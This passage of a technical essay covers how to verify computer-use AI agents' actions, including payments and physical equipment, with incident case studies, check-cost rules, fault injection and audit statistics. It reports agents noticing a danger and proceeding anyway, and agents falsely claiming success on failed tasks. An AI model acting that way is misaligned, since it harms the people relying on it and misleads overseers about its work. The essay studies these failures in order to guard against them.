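An instruction to pause and reflect before each step reduced blind intentions from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1, with smaller improvements for most other models. Some agents recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the huge partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then continued because the user had requested it.

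The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked this behavior, so the average of 80.8 percent doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The judge agreed with people in 93.75 percent of 48 sampled runs, but all of these came from GPT-4.1, and about one in 11 of the judge's findings of blind intention was wrong. The results also don't show how often the added instruction would make an agent stop needlessly. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be more careful.

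Newer results are less direct evidence. In tests of the phone agent VeriGUI, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a failed action. This is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues would have counted an agent that stopped to ask for help as failing to recover. In VeriGUI's training examples, the right response to an unchanged screen was typically a corrected version of the same action. That is sensible when a tap misses a menu, but after a click on Submit in a payment form, such training could teach the agent to pay again.

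Less encouragingly, Han and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, without completion checks, claimed success on nearly all the OSWorld tasks it failed. None of these tests included a payment whose outcome was uncertain, so it is unknown how often current agents would pay twice.

A company therefore shouldn't rely on instructions alone to prevent a second payment. The program that carries out the agent's clicks could keep a list of invoices for which it has already clicked Submit. If it can recognize the payment screen and read the invoice number, it can block another click for the same invoice until a lookup shows that the first payment didn't go through or a person approves the click.

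## Screens that control physical equipment

Mistakes with physical equipment can be harder to reverse than mistakes with payments. A company can ask a supplier to return a duplicate payment, but if an agent opens the wrong valve on a chemical plant's control panel, the tank may be empty before anyone notices, and closing the valve won't refill it.

When a button on the screen moves a valve, a microscope stage or a pump, the effect lies outside the computer. The control software has only a sensor's reading of the valve's position or, without a sensor, a record of the commands it sent. The effect also takes time, since a large valve may need many seconds to close. The same command doesn't always have the same result. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which discusses automated microscopes, names as obstacles imprecision and hysteresis, in which a part's response depends on its earlier movements.

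### A light that showed the command

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as designed, to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that a control room light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak continued for over two hours.

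The plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. It was meant to help with this kind of failure, but it showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, and the operators needed to know whether it had closed. A clicking tool that returns "success" once it has sent a click has the same defect.

The operators also watched the water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve. The level was high, so they worried that the system was filling completely, and they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the reactor core uncovered. According to the commission, the core would not have been damaged if they had not cut the water, even with the valve stuck open.

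A reading can mislead people who use it to judge something else, as it did when the operators used the level in one tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. Pressure was a better clue. When a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, the water level rose while the pressure fell. After about 20 minutes, staff there closed a block valve, a backup that can stop the leak.

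### Corrected settings that the machine had not taken up

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with X-rays or directly with electrons. X-ray treatment needed a much stronger electron beam, which struck a metal target to produce the X-rays.

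In one of the accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", and pressed Return several times to keep the other values. The screen now showed the correct prescription.

But the software had already begun to prepare the machine for X-rays. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and because of a programming error, the software checked for edits only while it set the first one. It missed a correction made later in those eight seconds. Another part of the program used the corrected entry and moved the hardware into position for electrons. The machine could then deliver the strong X-ray beam without the target in its path.

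At Three Mile Island, the light showed that a command had been sent, but the valve hadn't carried it out. On the Therac-25, the screen displayed the newer of two commands while part of the machine still followed the older one, so comparing the screen with the prescription would not have revealed the error. Detecting it required reading the actual settings of the magnets and the beam hardware after the last edit.

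*The Operator Interface* describes the console's own check. Operators set treatment values by hand and then typed them at the console, which displayed "verified" if the two sets matched. Operators complained that this took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy the values by pressing Return. The console could then display "verified" after comparing a value only with its own copy.

### How control engineers confirm a movement

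A common remedy is to fit sensors that don't depend on the command. Many valves have two limit switches. The moving part presses one when the valve is fully open and the other when it is fully closed.

| Open switch | Closed switch | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | Released | The valve is open |
| Released | Pressed | The valve is closed |
| Released | Released | The valve is moving, has stuck partway, or a switch has failed |
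| Pressed | Pressed | At least one switch is faulty |

If a valve has only an "open" switch, a broken wire could make the valve look closed. If it also has a "closed" switch, the control software can detect that something is wrong.

The software then compares the command with the measured position and raises an alarm if they disagree. They always disagree while the valve is moving, so the alarm also needs a time limit. For a valve that can stop at any position, the software raises the alarm if

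$$|u-y|>\delta\quad\text{for longer than } T$$

where $u$ is the commanded position, $y$ the measured one and $\delta$ the difference the engineers tolerate. They set $T$ slightly above the slowest healthy movement. If it is too short, every normal closing triggers an alarm, and people soon ignore it. Too many alarms can hide the important one as well. More than 100 went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the printer that recorded them fell over an hour behind.

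Engineers use select-before-operate to prevent someone from closing the wrong valve, which these measures don't do. The control software first sends a selection, such as "valve 12, close", and the device confirms receiving it. The software then sends a separate command to operate, which the device rejects if it doesn't match the selection or arrives too late. DNP3, a communication protocol that electric utilities use, works this way.

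An agent may see this exchange as a pop-up that names the valve and has an Execute button. It should compare the name with its instructions before clicking Execute. However, some panels show a similar pop-up without contacting the device, in which case the name confirms only which valve the agent clicked.

### Closing one valve

Suppose an agent has to close valve 12, which lets 50 liters of water a second into a tank. The valve normally closes in 8 seconds, and an alarm goes off if it hasn't closed within 12 seconds. The selection stays valid for 15 seconds because a model can easily take several seconds to read the pop-up.

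| Time | If the valve works | If the valve jams halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent selects valve 12, and the device confirms | The same |
| 10:00:07 | The agent clicks Execute, and the panel shows "CLOSE" | The same |
| 10:00:08 | The open switch releases | The same |
| 10:00:11 | The valve is halfway | The valve stops |
| 10:00:15 | The valve presses the closed switch | Neither switch is pressed |
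| 10:00:17 | The flow meter reads zero | The flow meter reads 25 liters a second |
| 10:00:19 | No alarm | Alarm: valve 12 has not closed |

An agent that waits two seconds and takes a screenshot at 10:00:09 sees the same panel in both cases. A suitable postcondition is that readings taken after 10:00:07 show the closed switch pressed, the open switch released and zero flow.

Up to 600 liters can enter the tank before the alarm, and another 1,500 can enter every minute after it. If the valve is jammed, clicking Close again may only overheat its motor. It is better to close another valve upstream, and ordinary control code should do this automatically if the tank could overflow before the model responds.

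### Agents at the instrument's own screen

Little published evidence exists about agents that run real equipment through the vendor's own screens. Many projects avoid those screens. *TEM Agent* (2025), for example, controls an electron microscope through the vendor's programming interface, which can set and read values such as the stage position.

*Owl-AuraID 1.0* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses the instrument makers' own screens. A robot loads the sample, and an agent operates the software for instruments such as electron microscopes and CT scanners. Experts first demonstrate each task, and the system turns the recording into a reusable procedure with adjustable settings and checks of what the screen shows. For instance, the agent can extend a measurement if the live preview looks too noisy.

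Deng and colleagues found that agents without such demonstrations were often unreliable on unfamiliar instrument software. They don't report how often the trained procedures succeeded or how often a check was wrong. Their examples show that the approach can work, but not how far a laboratory could trust it.

*LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides work on eight simulated instruments into 96 steps and determines success from each simulator's internal state. GPT-5.5 averaged 72.6 percent on single steps, compared with 92.4 percent for people, but completed only 26.3 percent of whole workflows. It completed 60 to 80 percent of workflow runs on three instruments and none on the other five.

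Steps that required continuous adjustment were especially hard. None of the 12 systems tested centered a laser spot on its detector. Extra checking by the agent didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.6 percent with VLAA-GUI, the agent whose completion checks had improved its results on office tasks, and 62.0 percent without it. Zou and colleagues blame wrong clicks, wrong adjustments and unsuitable attempts at recovery.

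On the X-ray diffraction simulator, GPT-5.5 completed the whole workflow in six of ten runs, yet it failed three of the workflow's steps in both of its isolated attempts at each. If it could do each step at least 60 percent of the time, the chance of failing all six isolated attempts would be less than 1 in 200. The isolated tests may have started from states that made these steps harder, so the single-step scores are at best a rough guide.

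*InfraMind* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on industrial software for managing data centers. The agent completed 76.7 percent of runs on a commercial product and 83.3 percent on an open-source one, with ten tasks on each. People judged whether the system had ended in the right state. The agent had learned the software by clicking through it on a virtual machine and restoring a saved copy after each click. This is a sensible way to explore safely, but restoring a copy can't bring back a real server that has lost power.

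### Six thousand steps and 6.5 nanometers

The most informative experiment used a programming interface, so it provides no evidence about reading screens. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents prepare the tip of a microscope that images single atoms. After every command that changed something, the software automatically returned the relevant measurements. A human expert checked the final images rather than relying on the agent's report.

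The same command could have different effects even when it was delivered perfectly. An agent applied the same voltage pulse twice to reshape the tip. The first pulse made the tip worse, and the second sharpened it.

In another run, the motor that moved the tip across the sample jammed, and nobody told the agent. It guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto glue and ordered longer movements. It later realized that it couldn't infer how far the motor had moved from the number of steps it had commanded. The operator then explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, and the agent commanded another 6,000 steps. The researchers later compared defects in images from before and after, and found that the tip had moved about 6.5 nanometers, a few dozen atoms at most. The agent still finished the task, and the expert accepted the result.

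Knowing about the jam from the start helped one model but not another. Claude Opus 5 moved 200 to 500 steps at a time, checked after each movement, and succeeded. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini received the same instructions but moved up to 3,000 steps at a time and failed. These few runs can't establish a general difference between the models, but short movements with a measurement after each are clearly safer.

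The experiment also produced a false confirmation. Cheng and colleagues secretly gave an agent a bent tip, and the agent reported that the image showed the atomic lattice. The operator rejected that claim. The agent eventually stopped without discovering that the tip was bent, and the human who took over couldn't obtain a fully satisfactory image either.

### Sensors that fail together

A second sensor helps less if the same fault can affect both. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of pilot projects by the consultancy noze, describes such a fault at the biotechnology company Genentech, where Claude controlled a machine that transfers liquids. Bubbles in a thick liquid changed the volume the machine drew up and also interfered with both ways of checking the transfer, the level sensors and the final optical reading. Claude tried again in the same well, which made more bubbles, and changed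 its approach only after someone explained the cause.

Engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. If each of two sensors fails with probability $p$, and a share $\beta$ of those failures comes from a common cause, then

$$P(\text{both fail})\approx\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If two sensors each fail with probability $p=0.01$ and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about 11 times as often.

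Sensors that measure different things are less likely to share a fault. A switch on a valve's motor can report "closed" when the shaft has broken and the valve is still open, but a flow meter downstream would detect the water. Giving the two sensors separate wiring and power also helps. If the sensors disagree, the agent should report the valve's position as unknown rather than choose the reading that lets it continue.

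### Interlocks that work without the agent

An interlock blocks an action unless a necessary condition is met. For example, it might stop a pump from starting while the outlet valve is closed. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had no hardware interlocks and relied on its computer alone for safety. A fault in the program could therefore harm the patient.

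An agent is a poor substitute for an interlock because it may be reading the same misleading screen that caused the problem, and it takes seconds to respond. In the tests of blind goal-directedness, some agents also identified a danger and went ahead anyway. Zou and colleagues recommend safety interlocks, human supervision and restricted permissions before anyone connects such agents to real instruments.

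InfraMind compares each button with pictures of known dangerous controls and, if one matches, either blocks the click or asks an operator. This is a useful additional safeguard, but a redesigned shutdown button might not match any of the pictures, whereas a limit in the equipment's controller applies regardless of how the button looks.

Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, announced in August 2026, puts safety limits in the driver, the software between the agent and the device. In a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers created six faults, including a rotated sample plate and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but six chosen faults are a small test. The standard also doesn't yet cover equipment without a programming interface, where an agent is most likely to need the screen.

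Restricting an agent's controls can delay its response to a fault. Cheng and colleagues had disabled the agent's control over the motor voltage for safety, so it had to rely on a person to apply the usual remedy for a jam. That delay is usually worth accepting for equipment that can injure someone or destroy a sample.

The interlock should have its own sensor, and the agent's login shouldn't have permission to switch the interlock off. If the agent's program stops responding, the controller should move the equipment to a safe position. Engineers have to choose that position for each device, because a fuel valve should normally close and a cooling-water valve may need to open.

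## Deciding how much to check and testing the checks

A company has to decide which of an agent's actions to check, and then find out whether the checks work. Confirming every click through a second channel would be slow and expensive, but with no checks at all the agent would eventually pay the wrong account.

### How small error rates add up

Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per long task in *OSWorld 2.0*. If each of $n$ actions independently works with probability $p$, the share of runs without an error is $p^n$.

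| Actions that work | Runs of 318 actions without an error |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 97% |

Real errors aren't independent. If the remote session freezes, every later click in that window fails too. For the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors. Suppose that 1 percent of actions still fail, but in bursts of ten. A burst then starts about once in 1,000 actions, so about 73 percent of runs have no error, compared with 4 percent if errors were independent. The other runs usually have ten or more errors each.

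Agents also recover from many errors. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, followed agents through 3,718 runs on phone apps, using 11 models. Of the successful runs, 51 percent contained a detour or a loop. Depending on the model and the instructions, agents found their way back from 56 to 86 percent of their detours. If an agent makes an error with probability $e$ per action and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the share of runs that end with nothing left to repair is

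$$\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 percent and those recovery rates, this is 25 to 64 percent of runs with 318 actions. The recovery rates come from phone tasks of at most 15 actions, so the result is only an illustration. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate in the study and the lowest recovery rate, perhaps because the few mistakes it made were hard ones.

A detour is usually visible because the agent ends up on the wrong page. After a silent failure, the agent has no reason to go back, so $r$ is close to zero unless a check finds the problem.

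### What checking costs

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) is the most detailed timing study, though it is already old. It timed one agent, Agent S2 with GPT-4.1, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Planning and reflection together took 75 to 94 percent of the running time, depending on the application. Reflection, in which the model judges whether its last action worked, took 16 to 45 percent. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model received the whole history again at each step. Reading the accessibility tree also added time, because the tree took 3 to 26 seconds to build.

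Newer checks seem to add less time. Suh and colleagues' precondition checks took about 1.5 seconds each, and marking the changes between two screenshots made tasks 13 to 16 percent longer.

*OSWorld 2.0* gives the cost per task in June 2026. When the agents took one action at a time, Opus 4.7 cost about $36 per task and Opus 4.8 about $76, or 11 and 40 cents per action. Checking every action separately would double the cost if each check cost as much as an ordinary step.

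The same tests suggest that an agent doesn't need to observe the result of every action separately. When Opus 4.8 could send several actions together, it averaged about 103 rounds of observing and acting per task, down from 190 when it sent one at a time. It completed 20.6 percent of the tasks with batching and 18.5 percent without. That difference is only two tasks, so batching may not have improved the completion rate, but observing less often evidently did little harm.

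### A rule for choosing checks

A check is worth its cost if

$$q\,d\,L > c+(1-q)\,f\,a$$

On the left, $q$ is the chance that the action fails silently, $d$ is the share of these failures that the check catches, and $L$ is the extra loss if nobody notices the failure in time. On the right, $c$ is the cost of running the check, $f$ is its false alarm rate, and $a$ is the cost of a false alarm.

If the agent can undo the action, $L$ covers correcting it later plus any harm done in the meantime. Otherwise, $L$ is the full loss, and the most important check has to come before the action.

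The table applies the rule to four actions in the supplier task. The probabilities and losses are invented. Each step of a check costs 40 cents, as with Opus 4.8. Every check catches 90 percent of failures and raises false alarms 5 percent of the time. Checking the scroll or the typing takes one step, reopening the supplier record takes five, and the checks before payment take ten. A false alarm costs $0.40 for the scroll, $0.80 for the typing, $5 for the supplier record and $10 for the payment.

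| Action | Chance of a silent failure | Loss if nobody notices | Can the agent undo it? | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Separate check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll to the invoice | 2% | $0.40 for a wasted step | Yes | $0.01 | $0.42 | No |
| Type 7042 | 1% | $4 for repeating the edit | Yes | $0.04 | $0.44 | No |
| Save the account number | 2% | $1,000 on average, if the payment goes to the old account | Yes, until the payment | $18 | $2.25 | Yes, before opening the invoice |
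| Pay the invoice | 1% | $3,000 on average, for example if someone has already paid | No | $27 | $4.50 | Yes, before clicking Pay |

A typing mistake costs little here only because the check after Save reads the same number. Without that check, the mistake could also cost $1,000, and checking the field would be worthwhile. A company therefore has to choose its checks together. After the payment, the agent or a script should still look at the list of sent payments, since a missing payment can be corrected.

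Nobody knows the exact chance of a silent failure when an agent starts work, so the break-even point is more useful than the expected saving. The check on Save is worth doing if more than about one save in 400 fails silently. The rule also relies on averages, so it is the wrong approach when a single failure could injure someone or ruin the company.

How much a check adds depends on the agent too. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes actions that only partly succeeded but returned responses that overstated the result. Across 27 pairs of runs, verification raised the share of agents' final claims that were correct by 52 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 26 to 78). In the main tests, however, a GPT model gained nothing from verification, apparently because it already reported its results cautiously.

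*Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with outdated experience of a tool often made their first change in a way that no longer worked. They failed in 183 of the 184 such runs where they didn't read the result back, and succeeded in 94 of the 97 where they did. The agents chose whether to read back, so this wasn't a randomized comparison, but the first change was wrong in both groups.

### Breaking things on purpose

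A company can test whether its checks catch failures by using fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause failures on a copy of the accounting program with invented suppliers. If the company waited for real failures instead, and 2 percent of saves failed, it would need about 2,500 saves to observe 50 failures.

| Fault | How testers can create it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
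| A click disappears | The program that sends the agent's clicks drops one and still returns "OK" | Notice that nothing happened, and look up the record before repeating anything that matters |
| A page arrives late | Software between the program and the server holds back the reply | Keep waiting, or record the result as unknown |
| A save shows success but stores nothing | The test database puts 3318 back just after the server confirms the change | Find 3318 in the reopened record and leave the invoice unpaid |
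| A dialog takes the keyboard focus | A small program opens a window just before the agent types | Deal with the window, then check which field has the focus |

Existing tools can do part of this for software that runs in a browser. *WAREX* (2025) adds network errors, delays and pop-ups to web benchmarks by changing the traffic between the agent's browser and the site.

Each faulty run needs a matching run without the fault, because an agent that refused every payment would pass all four tests. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests verifiers with such pairs. For example, the researchers imitate a silent write failure by removing a stored value that a tool had reported, and they keep that value in the matching record. A good verifier rejects the altered record and accepts the other.

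Testers should also vary how long a fault lasts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), temporary faults such as a locked database clear on a retry half the time, while permanent faults such as a missing permission never do. An agent that always retries would do well on the temporary faults but badly on the permanent ones.

Some planned faults never occur because the agent doesn't reach the step that would trigger them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts occurred in 99 percent of the runs meant to have them, but missing tools occurred in only 71 percent and changed tool formats in 74 percent. Counting runs where the planned fault never occurred as successes would make the agent look better than it is.

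*SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though the agents had different information. One agent may never have opened a screen that showed 3318, while another may have opened it and paid anyway. The first needs an additional check, and the second needs to act on the evidence it already gets, so the test log should record what each agent could see.

Testers can easily plant faults that their checks are bound to catch. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector caught all 32 planted silent failures with GPT-5.1 and all 21 with an open Qwen model. But the planted faults removed exactly the tools that the detector's rules checked for, so the perfect score was guaranteed, as the paper acknowledges. Someone who didn't write the checks should choose the faults. Some of the faults should also change the screen, unlike those that Zhang and colleagues injected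 for VeriGUI. A static checker such as MalvaGuard can find missing checks before any run, but testing whether the existing checks work requires a fault.

### What existing test sets have found

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied each of nine common disturbances to OSWorld's 369 tasks, making 3,321 tasks. The disturbances include pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, accidental clicks, minimized programs and a lost network connection. The best existing agent they tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2 percent of the undisturbed tasks and an average of 18.7 percent of the disturbed ones. It completed only 10.3 percent of the tasks with pop-ups, and sometimes clicked on the pop-ups even when the button it needed was in full view.

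The researchers then trained the agent further and added an "onlooker", a model that looks for errors before the task starts and describes every change on the screen. The average rose to 22.9 percent. These agents are very weak by current standards, and the scores measure finished tasks, not how often a check was wrong.

Stronger models have trouble too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agent programs running on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 with 42 kinds of disturbance. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell by 14 to 79 percent relative to its undisturbed level. Timing problems caused the largest drop (35 percent) and changes in appearance the smallest (16 percent), which is consistent with studies of flaky tests that found waiting to be important. As in OSWorld-Pro, an AI judge worked from recordings and could have missed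 a save that failed without any visible sign.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents BreakingWeb, the most relevant test set for silent failures. It uses seven imitation websites, including a shop, a bank-like trading site and a patient portal. Agents attempted 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault, and a program scored each attempt by checking the data stored on the server. Every fault had to be repeatable, realistic, detectable and possible to work around.

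The faults lowered the success rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. People's success rate fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task. In 75 percent of the failures the researchers classified for these agents, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

One group of faults closely matches the false save in the supplier example. The website received a forged reply that the change had succeeded, but the server stored nothing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, got the forged reply and stopped without looking at the order. Agents failed 70 percent of the 504 runs with such faults. The same agents failed about 44 percent of all tasks on the normal sites, so the forged replies may not have caused all the failures in those runs. But many agents didn't read the record again, which was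 all they needed to do to detect the fault.

Three other agents worked from screenshots alone, as an agent on a remote desktop must. They did much worse even without faults, and two of them failed mostly by repeating the same action. The tested models are also no longer the newest, so a company should use these results as a source of faults to try, not as an estimate of how well its own agent would do.

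### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | Effects that are missing or wrong without any warning | Share of all attempted actions of that type |
| False alarms | Actions that worked but that a check reported as failed | Share of the actions that worked |
| Duplicates | Effects that happened more than once | Number per 1,000 intended effects |
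| Time to detection | Time from the failed action to the first warning | Median and longest time |

How quickly a check must detect a wrong account number depends mainly on when the agent clicks Pay, which could be within ten seconds of entering the number or more than three hours later.

Testers need a reliable record of what happened. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for older software, gets one by comparing the database before and after each run, much as *Fara-1.5* does. LegacyWorld uses the term "invalid success" for runs in which the agent reports success but returns a wrong value, such as another patient's number.

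Fault injection measures how many failures a check catches, but not how often failures occur in real work. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which includes convincing success messages for checks that never ran, warns that its list of faults doesn't show how often they occur in practice. A company can estimate how many failures go undetected by multiplying the check's miss rate by the real failure rate. If a check catches all 50 injected false saves, it probably misses fewer than 6 percent of such failures. If 2 percent of real saves fail, at most about 0.12 percent of all saves would then fail undetected. This estimate holds only if real failures resemble the injected ones, which the company can find out only by examining real work.

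### What 300 clean cases can show

In an audit, someone takes finished cases at random and compares each with outside evidence, such as the supplier's letter and the bank statement. If the true rate of silent failures is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

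| Cases with no silent failure | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An audit of 300 cases that finds no silent failures therefore supports a failure rate below about 1 percent. If the audit finds one, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and the company would have to audit about 475 cases in total, with no further failures, to get back below 1 percent.

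The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every failure and that the cases are a fair sample. Three hundred payments from one quiet afternoon would be weak evidence of the failure rate at the end of the quarter. Unusual running times are a good reason to check additional cases, but cases chosen this way don't belong in the random sample.

A failure rate of one percent may also be far too high. In 10,000 payments of $4,200 each, it would mean up to 100 silent failures, involving up to $420,000. A script can easily reconcile every payment with the posted list, so sampling makes more sense for results that a person has to judge, such as whether the agent read a supplier's letter correctly.

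The result applies only to the version that the company audited. A new model, changed instructions or an update to the accounting program can introduce failures that none of the 300 cases contained. The company can repeat the injected faults overnight before it releases the new version, and then audit a few cases each week. If it audits 20 random cases a week, it has a 64 percent chance of finding a silent failure in the first week when 5 percent of cases fail silently, but only an 18 percent chance when 1 percent do.
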